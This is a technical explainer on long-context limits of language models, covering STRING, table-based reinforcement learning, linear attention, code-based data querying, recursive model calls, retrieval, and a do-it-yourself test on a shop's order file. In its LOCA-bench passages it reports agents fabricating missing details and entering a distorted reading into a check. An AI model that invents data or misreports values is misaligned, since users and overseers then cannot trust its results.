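A text of 2,048 tokens has 1,024 pairs of tokens that are 1,024 tokens apart, but only one pair that is 2,047 apart, the first and last tokens. If every text had exactly this length, 25 percent of all pairs would be at least 1,024 tokens apart and 6 percent at least 1,536. Distant pairs make up a smaller share of real collections because some texts are shorter, and a text of 1,000 tokens has no pairs 1,000 or more tokens apart. In SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens, the shares are below 20 percent and 5 percent, respectively, when the training length is 2,048 tokens.

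A question at the end of the shop's file is 98,000 tokens away from order 1042. Even a text of 131,072 tokens contains only about 33,000 pairs of tokens that far apart, a quarter of the number of neighboring pairs.

To test the explanation, An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, one in sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other in sequences of 4,096. After every 10 billion tokens, they measured each model's effective length, the greatest length of text at which it could still return at least two of four hidden six-digit numbers. The model trained on longer sequences reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion.

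However, both models reached an effective length of 1,280 after training on about 100 billion pairs each at that distance. The explanation predicts this result, but the evidence comes from two small models and one collection of text. Longer sequences also change more than the pair counts, because they give each prediction more text to draw on.

### Reusing familiar distances

If rare distances are the problem, a model might do better when the software replaces them with common ones. An and colleagues built a method called STRING that does this without any further training. In a window of nine tokens, the last token is at these distances from the nine tokens, counting itself:

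```
original:      8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 0
after STRING:  5 4 3 2 1 0 2 1 0
```

The method drops the three largest distances and shifts the others left to fill the gap. It then adds a small constant to the shifted distances so that the nearest tokens remain the nearest. For Llama 3.1, which has a window of 131,072 tokens, the shift is a third of the window and the constant is 128. The model would therefore process order 1042 as if it were about 54,400 tokens away instead of 98,000. The distance between an order's status and its own number would stay at 6.

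The table shows the percentages for two sizes of Llama 3.1 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens:

| Test | 8B | 8B with STRING | 70B | 70B with STRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one hidden number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Look up the value for a key | 42.0 | 83.0 | 2.2 | 76.1 |
| Trace variables (RULER) | 70.4 | 88.1 | 59.2 | 95.6 |
| Aggregate (RULER) | 36.2 | 37.6 | 39.8 | 50.0 |
| All RULER tasks | 77.0 | 80.0 | 66.6 | 81.7 |

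The 70B model could always find a hidden number but almost never the right value among many similar keys. Changing the distances with STRING raised its lookup score by 74 points without further training, so the model evidently could already look up a key but could not do so at long range. STRING raised the overall RULER score by 15 points for this model and 31 for Qwen2 72B. Aggregation improved much less, by 10 points for the 70B model and barely at all for the 8B, so something other than rare distances must limit how well these models combine many items.

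The gains don't prove that rarity was the cause. An and colleagues also adapted several older methods to keep the model within two-thirds of its training length, as STRING does. On the test with four hidden numbers, these methods averaged 67 to 73 percent across seven models, compared with 68 percent for the unmodified models and 86 percent for STRING. So avoiding rare distances was not enough by itself. The older methods may distort the remaining distances more than STRING does, which could cancel the benefit.

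A drawback of STRING is that two different tokens can have the same distance. In Llama 3.1, a token 44,062 positions back is assigned a distance of 500, the same as the token that is actually 500 positions back. The model then has to distinguish them by their content, which is easy when one comes from an essay and the other is a number, but harder when both describe refunds.

### What lies at those distances

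Counting pairs doesn't measure whether the distant token was useful. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) separated usefulness from the number of pairs by training tiny models on artificial sequences. Every sequence was 4,096 tokens long, so the number of pairs at each distance stayed the same. They varied only how far information persisted. Each sequence consisted of blocks, from 32 to 2,048 tokens long, whose tokens were noisy copies of one hidden value.

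Models trained on longer blocks relied on RoPE's slower rotations, which can represent longer distances without ambiguity. The typical rotation speed, in radians per token, was about 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the researchers' derived value of π divided by the block length. What a model learns about position therefore depends on where the useful information is as well as how often each distance occurs. The experiment did not measure retrieval, so it qualifies the explanation by An and colleagues but does not refute it.

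Slowing the rotations to enlarge a window works on prose partly because the pattern of useful distances in a long text is roughly a stretched version of the pattern in a short one, so stretched rotations still fit. In a data file, only some distances stretch. The last order gets farther from the top of the file with each order added, but a status is always 6 tokens from its order number.

Other support for the position-frequency explanation is mostly indirect. *LLM2IR* (2026) cites LongRoPE2, an earlier study that found that the slowly rotating parts of RoPE remain undertrained even after fine-tuning for a longer window. The reweighting experiment by Zhu and colleagues is better evidence because it strengthened the long-range training signal without changing the documents.

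### From long documents to long questions

Fang and colleagues note that developers save computation by pretraining on short sequences and moving to longer ones later. Zhu and colleagues describe doing this in stages as common practice, and they lengthened the training sequences for one of their models from 4,000 tokens to 8,000.

This late stage of training has two weaknesses. Good long documents are scarce, so developers also generate synthetic ones, which An and colleagues warn can introduce biases. The loss is also still an average over predictions that mostly depend on nearby text. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) argues that long documents alone don't ensure that a model uses long inputs reliably. It proposes continuing to train a small memory inside the model on the user's prompt while the rest of the model stays fixed.

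The next stage is fine-tuning on instructions and answers, where long examples can be very rare. According to *Skrull* (2025), 99.89 percent of the examples in Meta's long-context fine-tuning data for Llama 3 average under 1,000 tokens, and the other 0.11 percent average about 37,000. Those few long examples still supply at least 4 percent of the tokens.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes complete answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. A model that gets every word of "The refunds add up to" right but the amount wrong does well on most of the sentence under the next-token loss, but can receive no reward for that answer in reinforcement learning.

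The next-token loss can also penalize a good answer. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) gives the example of "cars are fast", which may get a high loss when the actual text is "automobiles move quickly". The paper proposes rewarding whole continuations instead, for models that keep their memory of the text in a state of limited size.

QwenLong-L1, from 2025, was an early use of reinforcement learning on long inputs. It started from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Researchers at Tencent later tested both models on seven long-input benchmarks, where QwenLong-L1 averaged 38.6 percent and the base model averaged 40.1 percent. QwenLong-L1 did better on four of the benchmarks and clearly worse on the other three, including OOLONG, which requires a model to combine many judgments. Training on long inputs, even with rewards for whole answers, evidently doesn't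 guarantee a general improvement.

### Reinforcement learning on tables

The Tencent researchers improved the same base model much more by training it on data built from tables. For *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning*, they collected more than 10,000 real tables on subjects such as finance, sports and health care, and loaded them into a database. A language model then wrote database queries, each with a matching question in ordinary language. Answering the questions required finding a particular value, calculating a sum or average, or joining information from several tables. The database ran each query to produce the correct answer.

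During training, the model received the table as text and had to answer without the database. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and another model marked them right or wrong. Each answer's influence on the training was

(its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets a value of 1.73, which makes it more likely in future, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them, so the researchers dropped questions that the model always or never answered correctly.

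The average over the seven benchmarks rose from 40.1 to 48.4 percent. Three other models gained between 4.8 and 8.9 points. The longest training tables had about 16,000 tokens, according to the researchers' description (their settings allowed inputs of up to 28,672), but the improvement extended to much longer inputs. These are the scores on OOLONG:

| Length of the test input, in tokens | Before | After tables of up to 4,000 tokens | After tables of up to 16,000 tokens |
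|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4,000 | 63.8 | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 62.8 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 38.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 28.8 | 39.5 | 45.3 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 38.5 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 26.3 | 31.8 | 39.0 |

Training on tables of at most 4,000 tokens raised scores at every length, including on inputs more than 16 times as long. Position frequency is hard to use as an explanation because those tables contained no distances above 4,000 tokens. The model must have learned something about how to work through data that it could apply at distances encountered in earlier training. Longer tables added to the benefit on inputs above 16,000 tokens, but across all seven benchmarks, the shortest tables accounted for 6.9 of the 8.2 points gained.

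The results are less consistent for individual models and tests. Qwen2.5 32B fell from 41 to 36 percent on OOLONG after the same training. Qwen3 32B got slightly worse on the longest MRCR inputs, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got worse on MRCR inputs of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens but better on longer ones.

The researchers credit the structure of tables. In prose, the information that one token gives about another falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the distance between them, so tokens 100 times farther apart share about a tenth as much information. In a table, cells in the same column are alike no matter how many rows separate them. With *m* cells per row, the shared information returns to the same level at distances of *m*, 2*m*, 3*m* cells and so on.

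Distant cells in a table can help predict the next value, but a model may not need them. A distant cell in the "status" column shows that the next value will be a status, but so does the cell one row up. The model does need the distant rows to answer a question such as "What do the refunded orders add up to?"

An experiment in the same study supports this. When the researchers filled the training tables with random words and asked only which word was in a given row and column, the gain fell from 8.2 points to 1.7. The questions were easier and the contents were meaningless, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those two changes, but structure alone accounts for about a fifth of the improvement.

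Some of the gain may come from more careful reasoning, which would raise scores on OOLONG even if the model got no better at using long inputs. The same training raised the 32B model's score by 10 points on AIME 2025, a set of 30 short mathematics problems, and by 12 points on a programming test. The study includes no model trained the same way on short questions without tables, so it doesn't show how much the tables themselves contributed.

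### More training or a different architecture

STRING and the table study both suggest that models have abilities ordinary training leaves unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this more directly by varying the architecture and the training separately. They trained models of about 340 million parameters on the same 15 billion tokens, one with ordinary softmax attention and four with types of linear attention, which stores the text in a fixed-size state.

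Models with different architectures, all trained identically, had to repeat a passage of 2,048 tokens exactly, with each wrong token corrected before they predicted the next. The softmax model predicted 95 percent of the copy correctly. DeltaNet, one of the linear models, managed 56 percent, not far above what it could have guessed without seeing the passage. So the rare chances to copy in ordinary text were enough to teach the softmax model to copy a long passage, but not enough to teach DeltaNet.

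The linear model's state was still large enough to hold the passage. After training specifically on copying, DeltaNet copied 4,096 tokens with 99.8 percent accuracy. In a separate experiment, a single layer of this type received 4,096 random key-value pairs in one input and returned the right value for 3,442 of them. Each key and value was a single token, far simpler than an order, but a fixed-size state can evidently hold much more than ordinary training teaches a model to use.

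Training DeltaNet only on copying sharply reduced its ability to predict ordinary text. The researchers therefore made two milder changes in the last fifth of ordinary training. They repeated some sentences later in the same text, and they used a variant of LongCE to give extra weight to tokens whose prediction benefited from distant text. On average, the four linear models improved by 18.5 points at extracting facts from documents and by 5.2 points at answering questions, but they got worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising by 2.0.

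The models in these experiments are very small, with windows of 4,096 tokens, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a frontier model. The results do suggest that training and architecture are partly complementary explanations. The architecture determines how much evidence a model needs before it learns to retrieve and how much it can hold, and the training signal determines what it learns within those limits.

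Training on more ordinary text would close the gap slowly. One of the 1.3-billion-parameter models needed a trillion tokens to reach an effective length of 1,400, whereas reweighting the loss or training on questions about tables brought large gains with little or no extra text. Better training may be nearly all that lookups need, because a trained model can produce the required leads in attention score even in long inputs.

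Even then, small errors add up when the answer is an identifier. When Lindqvist and Orvieto used both of their changes throughout training, their best linear model correctly predicted 98 percent of the tokens in hidden items, given the correct tokens before each one. On a similar set of tests, it wrote the whole item correctly only 66 percent of the time. Without the changes, the figures were 92 and 46 percent. This problem would affect random database keys most, because they split into many tokens.

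It is less clear how much training helps with totals. Training can teach a model to list the 160 refunds and add them step by step, but it can't make one attention head output an exact sum, and attention dilution still makes the task harder as files grow. In the Tencent study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (2025) scored 78 percent on OOLONG, far above the 51 percent of the best table-trained model. Google's model differs in size, training and probably architecture, so we can't tell from the score which of these made the difference. The score does show that the smaller models' weakness is not a fixed limit for language models in general, although 78 percent would still be too low for a shop that needs its accounts to balance.

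## Querying the data with code instead of reading it

A program can add up the refunds without a model reading all 2,000 orders. The user stores the file where code can open it, and gives the model the schema, three sample orders and the question. The model then writes something like this:

```python
import json

orders = json.load(open("orders.json"))
refunds = [o for o in orders if o["status"] == "refunded"]
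print(len(orders), len(refunds), round(sum(o["total"] for o in refunds), 2))
```

A computer runs the program and returns three numbers: 2,000 orders, 160 refunds and the sum. The schema, samples, program and result take up a few hundred tokens, compared with about 100,000 for the file.

The computer now handles most of the steps that models do unreliably. The loop visits every order, so the result doesn't depend on an order's position in the file or how much attention it gets. The JSON parser matches the brackets, so an amount can't be assigned to the neighboring order. The code adds complete numbers instead of fragments such as "618" and "50". The model still needs attention to understand the question, choose the right fields and report the result, but a file of 20,000 orders would not make any of that harder.

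These advantages depend on a computer running the program. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) compared how accurate coding models were when they reasoned in words, simulated running code themselves, or had a computer run it. Switching from words to simulated code made little difference, but every model was most accurate when a computer ran the code. If a chat assistant shows a program and a total, the user has reason to check that the assistant ran the program.

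### Errors that remain

The program finds refunds by looking for the exact status "refunded". If an older checkout system wrote "Refunded" for 12 of the 160, the program would skip them and print a total for the other 148. It also treats "total" as the amount the shop paid back, which is wrong for a 900-dollar order with a partial refund of 100 dollars. If the user asks for refunds of at least 500 dollars, a program that tests for more than 500 will leave out any refund of exactly 500.

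A model that reads the file may miss different orders on each attempt, so asking twice can expose the problem. Rerunning a program with a wrong condition does not expose the error, because the program returns the same wrong total every time.

A program that runs without an error message can also give the wrong result. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, had four open models translate 20 questions about Java software into queries for a code-analysis tool. The queries ran in 98 to 100 percent of the trials but returned the right result in only 30 to 43 percent. The models were fairly old and the query language is obscure, so Python programs for a list of orders should do much better. The two larger models reached 55 and 58 percent when they only had to fill in a fixed form and ordinary software built the query from it. A shop that often asks similar questions could use such a form, with a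 field, a comparison and a value.

For a single question, an easier safeguard is to have the model first print every status in the file with its count. The inconsistent spelling would show up in the line "Refunded: 12", but probably not in three sample orders.

When data is far larger than any context window, a model needs programs to combine figures from millions of records. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on real databases that average 4.6 million records, or about 110 million tokens. The models had to decide whether a database supported a claim, contradicted it or could not settle it. More than half of the models scored below 55 percent, and both commercial and open models had trouble recognizing when there was no evidence. Writing the right query is itself difficult because each claim involves an average of 11 tables, and the data has missing values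 and inconsistent formats.

### The same tasks with more data

In many applications, a model has to collect data through tools before analyzing it. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) adapts 15 tasks of this kind, such as finding products that are low in stock or entering every final exam in a spreadsheet. The tools imitate email, spreadsheets, an online shop, a university course system and large databases.

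The instructions for each task stay the same while the data grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. There are seven sizes and five versions of each task at each size, which makes 75 runs per size and 525 in all. A script compares the agent's final files and records with the correct ones, and a run either passes or fails. These are the percentages that passed:

| Model | 8,000 tokens of data | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
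|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

The sizes in the table measure the tool results an agent would have to read to see all the relevant data, not the number of tokens in the model's context window. The two can differ because an agent can read only part of the data, read some of it twice, or filter it with code, and its own reasoning also takes up space.

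With 128,000 tokens of data, Claude Opus 4.5's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its 200,000-token window. The test software cut off the oldest part of the conversation, so Claude's scores at the largest sizes partly reflect lost input. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the same problem. But Claude's score had already fallen to 65.3 percent with 64,000 tokens of data, when its runs averaged 114,000 tokens, well within the window.

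Truncation can't explain the results for the other two models in the table. GPT-5.2 never averaged more than 158,000 tokens in its 400,000-token window, and Gemini 3 Flash used at most 142,000 of its 1,050,000. Both still lost more than two-thirds of their accuracy. Part of the decline must come from the extra work, because a larger university has more exams to enter and one wrong entry fails the run.

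Zeng and colleagues describe four types of failure that became more common as the data grew. In one task, the agent fetched the first 100 products from a shop with more than 200, found no match and stopped. In another, it failed to combine its sources, recording the exams from course announcements but ignoring those in emails. It also broke explicit instructions, for example by changing column names it had been told to keep.

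The fourth type of error is a distorted value. An agent retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61 for a factory machine, then typed 2.46 into the program that was supposed to check it. The machine was within its normal range, but the report listed it as faulty. Code protects against this only if the program reads the data itself.

### Keeping tool results out of the window

With programmatic tool calling, a model writes a program that calls the tools, instead of calling them one at a time and reading each result. Suppose the shop's order service returns 100 orders per page. Twenty direct calls would put all 100,000 tokens in the window. A program can instead request every page in a loop, add up the refunds and print the total. According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the program pauses at each call while the developer's software supplies the result, and only the program's final output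 reaches the model.

Zeng and colleagues compared this method with five others on 128,000 tokens of data:

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Clear old tool results | 40.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| Clear old reasoning | 37.3 | 28.0 | 12.0 |
| Summarize the history | 36.0 | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Tell the model how much space is left | 41.3 | 33.3 | 4.0 |
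| Keep notes in files | 44.0 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Call tools from programs | 49.3 | 30.7 | 24.0 |

Calling tools from programs gave GPT-5.2 eight more successful runs and shortened its average run from 141,000 to 102,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 34.0 to 40.0 percent with the researchers' version of programmatic tool calling and to 49.3 percent with Anthropic's. Clearing old results gave GPT-5.2 one more successful run, a gain of 1.3 points. Keeping notes helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini but not DeepSeek.

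More elaborate software can also lower scores. Claude's score fell to 26.7 percent in Anthropic's ready-made agent framework, where it started helper agents without the tools they needed, used up much of its context window, and eventually made up some of the missing details.

The savings depend on the task. Anthropic reports that programmatic calling reduced billed input tokens by about 38 percent on a project-management test, with no change in accuracy. On customer-service tasks with only one or two calls per turn, it cost about 8 percent more and did not improve scores. If the model has to think about each result before choosing the next call, a program can't skip that step.

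### Letting a model call itself

Some questions about a data file are hard to answer with a short program. Suppose each refunded order has a note from the customer, and the shop wants to count the refunds for damaged goods. If one customer writes "arrived in pieces" and another writes "the shade had a crack", a search for "damaged" would miss both.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, combine code with further calls to a model:

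1. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model how long the input is and how it begins, but does not put the rest in the window.
2. The model writes code to inspect or divide the input, and sees a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
3. The code can send any part of the input to a fresh model call and store the reply in another variable. It can do this in a loop.
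4. The model continues until it stores an answer in a variable reserved for that purpose.

For the customer notes, the code could select the 160 refunds, send them to the model ten at a time and count the "damaged" replies. The model would need to judge only ten notes per call.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5, using the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls inside the code. The table gives scores in percent and the average cost per question:

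| Test and input length in tokens | Direct reading | Code only | Code with model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about program code, 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research across 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| OOLONG, 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| OOLONG with pairs of entries, 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

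In the first two tests, direct reading did badly partly because some or all of the inputs exceeded the window. Most of the gain there came from storing the input outside the window, and the model calls added little. On OOLONG, where the model has to judge what each entry means, code alone did worse than direct reading, and code did better only with the model calls.

Costs varied widely around the average. The median run was cheaper than reading the input directly, but some runs continued for a long time without finding an answer. Allowing the inner calls to make further calls helped GPT-5 on most tests, but it lowered the OOLONG score of Qwen3-Coder, which made more programming errors, from 48 to 26 percent.

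Attempts to repeat the results have had mixed success. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested two open models on 20 questions per condition. On OOLONG, the recursive method raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 0 to 42 percent but lowered Kimi K2's from 87 to 60 percent. The zero is misleading because DeepSeek had found answers but written them as long explanations, which the scoring method rejected. Both models found a single hidden fact every time when they read the text directly, but only 85 and 90 percent of the time with the recursive method. DeepSeek's average time for that task rose from 3.6 to 89 seconds.

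Two larger comparisons found a gain on OOLONG, but an ordinary coding agent did better. In Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, the model was GPT-5 and the inputs averaged 536,000 tokens. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and inputs of about 128,000 tokens:

| Method | GPT-5, score | GPT-5.6 Sol, percent correct and cost |
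|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 59.2 | 64 ($0.69) |
| One search for excerpts | 45.5 | Not tested |
| Repeated searches for excerpts | 31.4 | 70 ($0.75) |
| Recursive language model | 64.4 | 78 ($3.70) |
| Coding agent | 71.8 | 86 ($0.22) |

The two columns are not directly comparable, since Cao and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct counts and split inputs above 200,000 tokens into overlapping parts for direct reading. But the coding agent ranks first in both columns and is also the cheapest in the second. It had the data in a file and could write and revise scripts. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) combined the two approaches by letting a script start further coding agents, each with its own tools. This raised GPT-5's score from 71.8 to 81.4.

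Another test by Pham and colleagues resembles a check for inconsistent records. It contains 700 memos, exactly 15 of which contradict facts established elsewhere. When GPT-5.6 Sol read the memos, it identified exactly those 15 in 44 percent of cases, at a cost of $1.17 per case. The recursive method succeeded in 92 percent of cases, at $7.23 per case. A coding agent that collected the facts in a table and checked them with one script got every case right, at $0.58 per case.

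Reading can still work better when the evidence is in prose. In a third test, the model had to search 120,000 tokens of varied documents for the five people who met several conditions, such as enjoying fruit. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 58 percent of the time when it read the documents and 42 percent when it used the same coding agent.

Dividing the work into short steps may explain much of why such agents succeed. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* reports that successful runs typically stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. Easier bugs also take fewer steps, so the short runs alone don't show that a shorter context caused the success.

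### What a search for excerpts leaves out

Retrieval also keeps most of a file out of the context window by giving the model only the excerpts that best match a question. It works for a question about one order but not for adding up all 160 refunds.

Retrieving only the records that match a search can also break the links between records. Suppose an order contains a customer number, the customer's record lists a region, and the region's record lists its manager, Ortiz. A user asks for the total refunds in the region that Ortiz manages. A search for "Ortiz" will find the region's record but not the orders, because they don't contain that name. A program can follow the links from every order to its customer and then to the region with two lines of code.

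The contradictory memos cause the same difficulty. One memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another puts her class on Monday at 9, and a third puts the Algebra 101 teacher's class on Friday at 2. No memo looks wrong by itself, and the one about Monday doesn't mention the course. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 percent of these cases by repeatedly searching for similar text and 44 percent by reading everything.

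Retrieval works better when each excerpt is a candidate answer. When Pham and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for all pairs of equivalent programs in a collection of 200, searching for similar programs raised its accuracy from 44 to 52 percent. Retrieval also lets models use very large collections. GPT-5 correctly answered 65 percent of questions about a collection of 100,000 web documents when given ten retrieved documents. A coding agent that used ordinary text search and scripts instead of retrieval software answered 88.5 percent correctly.

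Adding retrieval software to that agent lowered its score to 84.0 or 78.5 percent, depending on the software. With the software, the agent ran fewer text searches, so Cao and colleagues suggest that it relied on the ranked results and explored less on its own. On 100 of the questions, the agent scored 89 percent when each document was a separate file and 83 percent when all the documents were in one JSON object.

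### A test on one's own data

Published scores can't tell the shop how well a particular model will read its orders. A small experiment can, if it changes one thing at a time:

1. **Make an answer key.** Write a program that answers the test questions, and check it by hand on 20 orders. Theologitis and colleagues obtained their correct answers in a similar way, by running database queries that human experts had checked.
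2. **Plant the answers.** In a copy of the file, delete all refunds above 500 dollars and insert ten new ones. The correct list then has ten orders whatever the size of the file.
3. **Set a baseline.** Use 2,000 orders, spread the planted ones evenly, and ask which refunds were above 500 dollars.
4. **Change only the size.** Repeat the question with 100, 500 and 1,000 orders. Then pad the 500-order file with unrelated text to the length of the full file. If accuracy drops with 2,000 orders but not with padding, the additional orders are the problem, not the length.
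5. **Change only the position.** Return to 2,000 orders and put all the planted ones near the beginning, the middle or the end.
6. **Change only the question.** With the baseline file, ask for the status of one planted order, the total of all ten, and the order that contains a certain item.

This makes 11 conditions, whereas testing every combination of four sizes, four placements and four questions would take 64. Each condition needs at least 20 runs, each with new planted orders. Even with 20 runs, 18 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 70 to 97 percent. Pham and colleagues paid 69 cents for GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 120,000 tokens and answer. At that price, the 220 runs would cost at most about 150 dollars.

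For lists, the user should record how many of the ten orders the model found, how many wrong ones it added, and how often the list was perfect. For totals, well-chosen refund amounts can help show which orders the model missed. If the ten planted refunds are $2,001, $2,002, $2,004, $2,008 and so on up to $2,512, with the amount above $2,000 doubling each time, every possible set of missing orders lowers the total by a different amount. A total that is $4,006 too low points to the refunds of $2,002 and $2,004. If the difference matches no combination of refunds, the model probably added incorrectly or included an order that didn't belong.

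The user can then ask the model the same questions, this time giving it the file and a tool for running code. This version of the test should include a planted refund whose label is spelled "Refunded" and another whose total is stored as text, because these are more likely to make a program fail than the length of the file. Both versions should include a question about an order that doesn't exist.
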